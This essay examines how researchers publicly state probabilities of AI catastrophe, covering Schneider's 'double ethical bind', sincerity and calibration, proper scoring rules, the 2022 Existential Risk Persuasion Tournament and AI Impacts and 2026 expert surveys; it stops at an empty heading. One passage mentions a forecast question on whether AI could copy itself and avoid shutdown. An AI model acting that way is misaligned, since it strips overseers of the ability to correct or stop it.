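# How Calibrated Should Researchers Be When Stating AI Risk Estimates in Public?

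## What is at issue when a researcher states a probability of AI catastrophe?

AI researchers now regularly tell journalists, legislators and the public how likely they think it is that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Scientists in other fields faced the difficulty of making such statements much earlier. In a 1989 interview with *Discover*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider called it the "double ethical bind". He explained that scientists owe the public the whole truth, with every caveat, but also want to prevent disaster. To do that they need public support, which requires media coverage, and the media cover those who offer frightening scenarios and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". Schneider knew of no formula for resolving this conflict. He said each scientist had to find the balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that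 meant "being both".

The passage then circulated for years in altered form. A comparison on the blog ClimateSight shows that the *Detroit News* soon ran a version without the promise to tell the whole truth, the phrase "double ethical bind" or the last sentence. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further. His article *Resources and Population*, in the newsletter of the American Physical Society, had Schneider recommend that scientists "consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor of the error only after the issue had gone to print, so APS News ran a correction and gave Schneider space to reply. Schneider (1996) reprinted the full passage there, with Simon's additions in square brackets. Eighteen years later, the campaign site DeSmog found, petitioners in an American court case quoted the passage with the invented words but without the brackets,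 and cited Schneider's own correction as their source.

Some critics had read Schneider's actual words and disliked them too. Roman, in *We Shouldn't Have to Choose Between Effectiveness & Honesty*, a letter to the same newsletter, granted that Simon had misquoted Schneider but thought the real interview meant much the same thing, because it treated honesty as something to weigh against other goods. The first commenter under Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005), a blog post about the doctored versions, also saw no substantial difference between them and the original. The complaint is partly justified. A scientist who leaves out doubts to get on television can mislead people without saying anything false, and the interview alone does not settle how much a scientist may leave out.

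Schneider's 1996 reply is more definite. It rejects the idea that ends justify means and proposes two ways out of the bind. One is to use metaphors that convey urgency and uncertainty together. Schneider's favourite was a pair of loaded dice: greenhouse gases load them, so bad rolls come up more often, yet nobody can predict a single roll or prove from it that the dice are loaded. The other is to keep a stock of longer writings, from editorials up to books, behind every short statement, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. (Most people who hear a soundbite will never open the book, which limits how much the second remedy can do.)

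The climatologist Judith Curry doubted that scientists in general face the bind. In her view, it arises when a scientist sets out to influence the public and policy, but not when a scientist talks to reporters about a new result (Curry, 2011). An AI researcher whom a reporter asks for the chance of catastrophe mostly can't avoid the bind this way, because the answer is a personal judgement rather than the result of an experiment.

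Schneider also advised scientists in that situation to tell their audience that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific matters, while "what to do" is a choice about values. When they offer a probability, he said, they should make clear whether it is objective or subjective and what it is based on. Curry excerpts a televised discussion from shortly before Schneider's death in 2010, in which he said he would not take 10% risks with the planet's life-support system and immediately called this a personal value.

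### Subjective probability and p(doom)

An objective probability, in Schneider's sense, is roughly a rate that someone can count. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay hostile to numerical estimates of AI doom, gives the example of the London merchant John Graunt. In 1662 he used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation.

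A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, given their evidence. The rules of probability require only that a person's numbers be consistent with each other. Someone who gives 0.1 to human extinction from AI must give 0.9 to its not happening, and at least 0.1 to "extinction or some other permanent disaster", since that includes extinction. Two people can both satisfy these rules while one gives extinction from AI a probability of 0.01 and the other gives it 0.9.

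The informal name p(doom) stands for a person's subjective probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It began as a joke on internet forums around 2009 and reached the newspapers in 2023. No fixed list of outcomes, deadline or set of assumptions comes with it, and this matters more than it may seem:

- **Outcome.** The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction alone. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano in 2023 gave about 50% to humanity's irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% to extinction. A newspaper headline carried the 50%.
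- **Deadline.** Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the post. Shendruk, retelling it a week later, moved the deadline up to 2030.
- **Assumptions.** The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving's 50% is a conditional estimate, meaning a probability that takes something else for granted. In this case it assumes that someone builds artificial superintelligence.

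Every p(doom) is subjective, and audiences do not always know it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title take it for an expert estimate, though no field has a record of predicting such events. Schneider's advice would help here, and researchers sometimes follow it. When Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, estimated the risk at around 20% in 2023, he named two of the inputs, which lets a listener see where to object. He gave a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity on a large scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his total.

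### Sincerity, calibration and framing

When people argue over whether a researcher "should have said" 10%, they may be arguing about any of three things.

A stated probability is sincere if it matches the one the speaker holds, both in size and in how vague it is. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Saying only "10%" would have conveyed a firmer belief than he seems to have.

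A person is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance occur. Calibration describes many judgements, so it cannot be assessed from a single estimate. Checking it for human extinction raises an additional problem.

Framing is the choice of which true things to say, in what words and with what emphasis. For example, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) correctly reports the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that the chance of AI extinguishing humanity is between one in five and one in three. He then adds that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison makes the estimate look extravagant in a sceptic's essay, but a campaigner could use the same sentence to frighten people.

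Four hypothetical speakers show how these can differ. Suppose a careful judge with all the available evidence and a long record of good calibration would put the chance of permanent catastrophe from AI this century at 10%. That total includes a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

Ana says the probability of AI catastrophe is 60%, and she sincerely believes it. But she is badly calibrated, because only about one in ten of the many events she has given 60% over the years happened.

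Suppose Ben, a researcher, believes the probability of AI catastrophe is 40%. He tells a parliamentary committee 10% because he expects its members to dismiss anyone who says 40%. The right figure happens to be 10%, but the committee still cannot rely on him, because he chose the number to suit his listeners. If new evidence halved his own estimate, he would still say 10%.

Carla believes the probability of AI catastrophe is 10%, and says so in an interview. When the interviewer asks what a catastrophe would look like, she describes only an engineered virus that kills everyone within a day. Everything she says accurately reflects what she thinks, but most viewers conclude that she puts the probability of everyone dying at 10%, when she puts it at 2%.

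Dev also believes 10%. He says he puts the chance of a permanent catastrophe this century at about one in ten, and that this is his own judgement, not a measured rate. He adds that most of that chance is for people losing control and about one in fifty for extinction, and that colleagues he respects would go much lower or much higher. He is sound on all three counts and needs less than half a minute, so a soundbite is not always as restrictive as Schneider feared.

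Schneider's actual words in the disputed 1989 interview, read uncharitably, permit Carla's conduct. The words Simon added permit something different, which is saying what one does not believe. Roman holds that Carla's conduct is no more acceptable than Ben's.

Ben is shading, which means stating a probability higher or lower than one's own to influence the audience. The temptation to lower a number, as Ben does, can be just as strong as the temptation to raise it. A researcher may lower it to sound sensible, keep the respect of colleagues, or spare an employer embarrassment. People who worry about exaggeration usually picture a researcher who raises the number to spur legislators to act or to get press coverage. Downward shading is probably also harder to detect, because a careful person with moderate beliefs would give a moderate figure too.

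A stated probability can be sincere but vague. Hubinger's ">10%" is a true report from someone who believes 11% or 70%. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that the probability is above zero, which almost anyone could say sincerely. Stating a lower bound like these is a form of framing, and it can leave a listener with very little information.

People mostly give one of three answers about what a researcher should do. Some want researchers to say exactly what they believe, along with their doubts and the basis for the belief. Schneider's 1996 reply and Roman's letter, despite their differences, both end up close to this view. Others want researchers to choose their words, and perhaps the number, according to what the audience will then do. Critics accuse people of this more often than anyone defends it in those terms, but there are serious arguments for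 it, based on the size of the stakes and the way audiences discount what they hear. Harford retells an extreme case, that of a court astrologer whom Louis XI meant to execute. Asked to foretell his own death, the astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. A third group would give no number. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that no observation short of the catastrophe could correct a p(doom), and that governments already pay for pandemic preparedness without an agreed probability of the next pandemic. Harford is also doubtful, and describes planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether mainframes or laptops would supply it.

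Giving no number also has drawbacks. "A serious risk" may mean 1% to one listener and 50% to another, and nobody can later show that the speaker was wrong. Harford recounts that this kind of vagueness in expert predictions led the psychologist Philip Tetlock to insist on measurable forecasts with deadlines.

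## Can an estimate of human extinction be calibrated at all?

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p she uses, the events to which she gives p happen a fraction p of the time. A weather forecaster can check this after a season or two by counting how many of the days she gave a 30% chance of rain turned out wet, and doing the same for her 10% and 80% days. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so nobody can assess it from the forecasts alone, however careful the reasoning behind them.

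### Scores that reward honesty

The best-known way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Call the outcome 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

(stated probability − outcome)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 10% costs 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the event occurs.

Suppose a researcher believes the chance of some event is 10%. If she says so, she expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she says 50%, the penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who believes b and states q expects a penalty of b(1 − b) + (q − b)². Only the second term depends on what she states, and it is zero only when she states her actual belief. Ben, the hypothetical researcher who believes 40% but tells a committee 10%, would expect a penalty of 0.33 instead of 0.24.

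A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster expects her best score when she states what she believes. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting competition website, gives the example of awarding points equal to the probability a person gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, someone who believes 10% expects 0.82 points for saying 10% and 0.90 for saying zero, so she does better by rounding down. Metaculus itself uses a logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), while the rival site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Both are proper. The main difference is that the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a person who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty that later forecasts cannot offset.

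Proper scoring rules encourage honesty only in people who care about their score. A researcher who hopes to change a vote in parliament may accept a worse score to do so.

Good calibration is also not enough to make a forecaster useful. If 20 of 100 possible events happen, a forecaster who gave every event a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events to prepare for. Her average Brier score is 0.16. Suppose her colleague gave 80% to 20 of the events, of which 16 happened, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 happened. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he gets a better score of 0.07 because his forecasts have resolution, which means they distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores in general can be split into calibration and resolution components, and that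 both qualities are desirable for reasons that don't depend on any score. A commentator who gave every new technology a 10% chance of disaster might turn out well calibrated without knowing anything about AI in particular.

### How many forecasts it takes

A bad forecaster can easily outscore a good one by luck. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of independent events a 10% chance, and another gives each 20%. The 10% forecaster gets the better Brier score if fewer than 15% of the events happen. After 20 events, the wrong forecaster has the better score 13% of the time if each event's true probability is 10%, and 21% of the time if it is 20%. After 100 events, those figures fall to 4% and 8%. It takes about 130 events to bring both down to 5%.

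This agrees with experience. Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, says that it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell forecasters apart reliably. Smaller probabilities require far more, about 1,500 events to tell a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 2% by the same one-in-twenty standard. A single event provides almost no evidence. If it doesn't happen, that outcome is only 1.125 times as likely under the 10% estimate as under the 20% estimate.

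Human extinction can happen at most once, and if it happens nobody will be left to score the estimates. Suppose a committee promises that in 2101 it will use the Brier score to grade everyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. It can do so only if people have survived, and in that case each person's penalty is the square of the probability they stated. Everyone therefore gets the best score by stating 0%, whatever they believe, so the Brier score is no longer proper, meaning that it no longer rewards people for stating what they believe.

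Estimates that include disasters with survivors avoid part of this difficulty, but each still concerns a single event whose outcome may not be known for decades. So nobody can show that a 10% estimate of AI catastrophe is calibrated. People can instead ask whether the speaker is well calibrated in general, and whether that skill carries over to this question.

### Substitutes for a score

The obvious substitute is the speaker's record on questions that have already resolved. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the problem as "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Skill over short periods may not last over long ones, and estimates of AI risk often extend 75 years ahead. A New York Fed analysis of decades of professional economic forecasts, reported in Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look*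 (2024), found that forecasters were fairly accurate about the near term but overconfident about conditions only a year or two ahead.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) add a statistical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a good record on everyday questions cannot show whether someone overestimates very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two answer different questions, detecting this takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score. About a hundred thousand are enough if both answer the same questions, because most of the luck then cancels out, but nobody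 has a record that long either.

Another substitute is to check that a person's estimates are consistent. The risk by 2050 cannot exceed the risk by 2100, and the risk of extinction cannot exceed the risk of a catastrophe that includes it. A person who gives 5% by 2050 and 3% by 2100 has made a mistake. But someone who gives 0.01% and 0.02% for the same years passes the test, as does someone who gives 80% and 90%, so the test cannot show whose estimates are more accurate.

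Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a more ambitious method for questions that nobody can resolve. The organiser divides people with strong forecasting records into two separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median answer. If everyone expects the others to work hard and get near the truth, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

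They tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 online participants, who forecast things like oil prices and Covid cases for the end of that month. One group could win $100 for the best Brier scores, another could win it for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group was told that the prizes would go to people at random. On a scale where lower is better and the control group's average is 0, the median participant scored −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring on a second measure, which used each person's full range of answers.

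That is a good result for questions with plenty of public evidence and an answer within four weeks. It's less clear that the method works for questions that lack these. Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters who estimate pandemic deaths over the next century and win only if their answers match. They might all say 500 million after serious modelling, 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The remedy is to assume that everyone knows at least one forecaster will work hard, and that hard work leads them all to the same answer.

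Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more work on AI extinction forecasts brings anyone closer to the truth. They also note that forecasters can now start from the medians published by earlier tournaments. The method can discourage sincerity, because someone who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group to say 0.4% does best by answering 0.4%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. On AI, though, people with strong credentials disagree enormously.

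### The tournament of 2022

The size of that disagreement became clear in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and explaining their reasons in writing. For dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. The organisers scored those predictions against the groups' actual forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring, and gave prizes for good written reasons.

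"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify, since even the Black Death took decades to kill about 20% of people. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

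| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups pass the consistency checks, yet the experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Four months of discussion hardly changed the gap, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

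Other explanations are less flattering to the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant complains of slow feedback, hasty notes and a large, mostly anonymous team, and a second doubts that written comment threads suited such complex topics. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI.

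Reciprocal scoring appears to give the sceptics only weak support. People who predicted others' answers well tended to give lower estimates of risk, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar also cautions that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them knew each other from years of discussing forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

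The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive debate, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, writing and talking on video calls. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's report on the debate, says that the worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring their estimates closer. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

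By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's near-term questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. One of the four was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%.

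The evidence that the experts were also right about extinction is weak. Across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple prediction that nothing would change. People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

Faster AI progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimates somewhat. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters were wrong about timing, correcting that error would leave most of the disagreement.

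### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should disregard probabilities of AI extinction. They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and think forecasts of AI's economic effects could help policymakers. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people an explanation. Citing a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't an explanation unless the forecaster can say how they arrived at it.

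An estimate might be based on past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a perfect reference class. Even so, the 2023 debate supports their objection. The worried participants started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, while the sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. Both patterns are real, and nobody has a neutral way to choose between them.

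Support for an extinction estimate might instead come from a model that people trust. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how frequency falls with size. AI risk depends on future technology and on how governments respond, and neither follows such a pattern. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) still found no consensus on the best methods for modeling AI risk, although the code of practice for the EU's AI Act tells developers to use "state of the art" ones. They describe promising work on breaking risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps and estimating each step. Doing the same for extinction would be much harder because nobody has observed most of the steps.

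That leaves personal judgement, and these estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the middle half of superforecasters' ranged from almost zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They decline to examine why estimates might be too low, arguing that those who want restrictions must prove their case. One possible reason is that both groups underestimated AI progress in their near-term forecasts.

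I'd grant most of these premises, but the conclusion is weaker than it looks.

A reader commenting under the essay objects that uncertainty about the risk also undermines the essay's own claims. If nobody can estimate the risk, then Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or that it would probably increase the risk, yet they say both. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

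When a government decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost, it implicitly makes a judgment about the risk, even if it never names a number. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth. The rule is worth the money if the probability of the disaster is above 1 in 10,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof, but that is a political principle and doesn't show that the risk is small.

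People who use vague words instead of numbers are usually still making the same guesses. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of about 0.015%. We can see how differently they and Khan understood "optimist" only because she gave a number.

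Numerical estimates can also be misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when it asked for odds instead of percentages. Commenters discuss this result under the institute's announcement. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, but this was a guess. When people rarely think about tiny probabilities, the figure they give may reflect the form of the question more than what they believe.

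Numbers also make forecasters accountable, though mainly for forecasts other than extinction. Superforecasters gave figures like 2.3%, so everyone can see that they underestimated AI progress. If they had written "unlikely", they could have claimed afterwards that they were roughly right. No result will expose a mistaken extinction estimate in this way, but when the estimate is a published number, others can see whether its author revises it if AI advances faster than the author expected.

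Some decisions don't require a precise estimate. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI extinction less than half a percent, yet when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, they gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the 2023 debate saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". But halting AI development would cost far more than funding more research, and whether it is justified could well depend on whether the risk is 0.4% or 20%.

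## How have AI researchers' stated estimates changed since 2016?

Although we can't score estimates of human extinction for accuracy, we can track whether they change and ask why. The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace led its surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI improved enormously between 2016 and 2023, but the median answer to the group's oldest question about catastrophe was 5% in both years.

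### The AI Impacts surveys

In that question, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In 2016, 352 authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences took part in the survey, and 738 took part in 2022. In October 2023, the team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six venues, and 2,778 replied.

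The later surveys also included direct questions about extinction. In the plainest version, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ..." of humanity. Another version covered the same outcome only when it happens because people cannot control advanced AI, and a third, new in 2023, set a limit of 100 years. Each respondent saw only one version, chosen at random.

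*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the medians below. The 2019 figure comes from a different team, which asked 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors the long-run question.

| Question | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | – | – | 5% | 5% |
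| The same, because people cannot control AI | – | – | 10% | 10% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | – | – | – | 5% |

Researchers' answers vary widely around the median. The 1,321 people who answered the plain extinction question in 2023 gave a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Five people who answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce the same median and mean. A sceptic who says the typical researcher answers 5% and a campaigner who says the average is 16% would therefore both be reporting the survey truthfully.

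Comparing answers to different questions can also produce a misleading trend. On the long-run question, the mean answer fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Estimates appear to have risen if the 2022 mean is instead compared with the 2023 mean for the plain extinction question, which was 16.2%.

Researchers did change their minds about timing. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2060 in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. This change need not affect answers to the long-run question, which assumes that such machines arrive and sets no deadline for the disaster. Researchers also became more concerned, although they did not give the worst case a higher probability. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to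 10% in 2022, and the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

The 2024 survey might show whether that lasted. Grace described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and the AI Impacts blog still had none in January 2026.

### Wording and response bias

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take a survey of AI researchers in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from the viewpoint of people who already expect doom. For some questions, respondents have to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts.

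The extinction questions don't require that assumption, and their medians are just as high, so the assumption alone cannot explain the results. But Dietterich is right that wording matters. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause human extinction, so it cannot be more probable than AI causing extinction in any way. Yet the median was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the plain version. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The small change in wording still doubled the median, which developments in AI between 2016 and 2023 did not do.

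The questions about timing show a larger effect. Respondents estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the two dates are so far apart.

Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If people with that view were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only about 17% of the people invited.

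Grace answers the charge of selection bias at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of those invited took part, which is normal for a survey of this size, and 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few could have quit over the questions about extinction. Some known biases would have lowered the survey's estimates. For instance, people with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates.

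Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey because the subject frightens them.

I find this convincing about response bias, but less reassuring about the quality of the estimates. If researchers who have hardly thought about the question give the same median as the rest, 5% may be roughly what a numerate person writes for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace rejects the suggestion that 5% stands for a tiny probability, because someone who believed 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. But AI Impacts does not present the forecasts as reliable, and Grace thinks they are mainly useful for refuting the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. Grace also concedes that some respondents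 had in mind disasters other than extinction, so "a 5% risk of extinction" may misdescribe what they meant.

A University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers seems to contradict all this. The survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), included an open question about what worried researchers most. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, answers "Our survey suggests not". Grace points out that only 4% of the researchers contacted for the UCL survey replied. But even if everyone had replied, the two surveys could both be right, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial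 or extreme concern.

### Surveys and panels in 2026

The highest recent figure comes from a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. These figures cover every cause, because the question did not mention AI. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely.

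Most people at the summit had chosen their careers because they already thought the danger was serious, so the difference between this 25% and the 5% from 2023 doesn't mean that experts had come to see the risk as five times greater.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, casts a wider net. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's estimates were:

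| If AI progress up to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are conditional estimates, so neither 2% nor 10% is what the experts think will happen overall. A rough overall figure is possible. *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the panel's earlier results, says that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle case lies somewhere from 2% to 10%, the total by 2100 comes to between 4% and 8%. (One reader disputes that summary of the scenario forecasts, and medians from many people don't combine as neatly as one person's beliefs would.)

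AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for the same outcome by the same date. This is about the closest comparison the surveys allow, and on it experts in 2026 look less worried than experts in 2022. The most likely reason is that they are different experts, since the tournament recruited many people with ties to effective altruism.

Estimates are much higher when "catastrophe" is defined much more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years, letting them see one another's reasons between rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carry on as they are. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5%. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million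 deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, whereas the other panel's 1% by 2030 is for the deaths of over 800 million people. A newspaper could describe either number as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result measures a policy preference rather than a probability estimate. The nearest earlier result is from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions and samples differ, but the gap is consistent with growing alarm.

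Kauk also asked 241 language models the plain AI Impacts question in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, which probably reflects what people have published, including these surveys.

### What individuals have said

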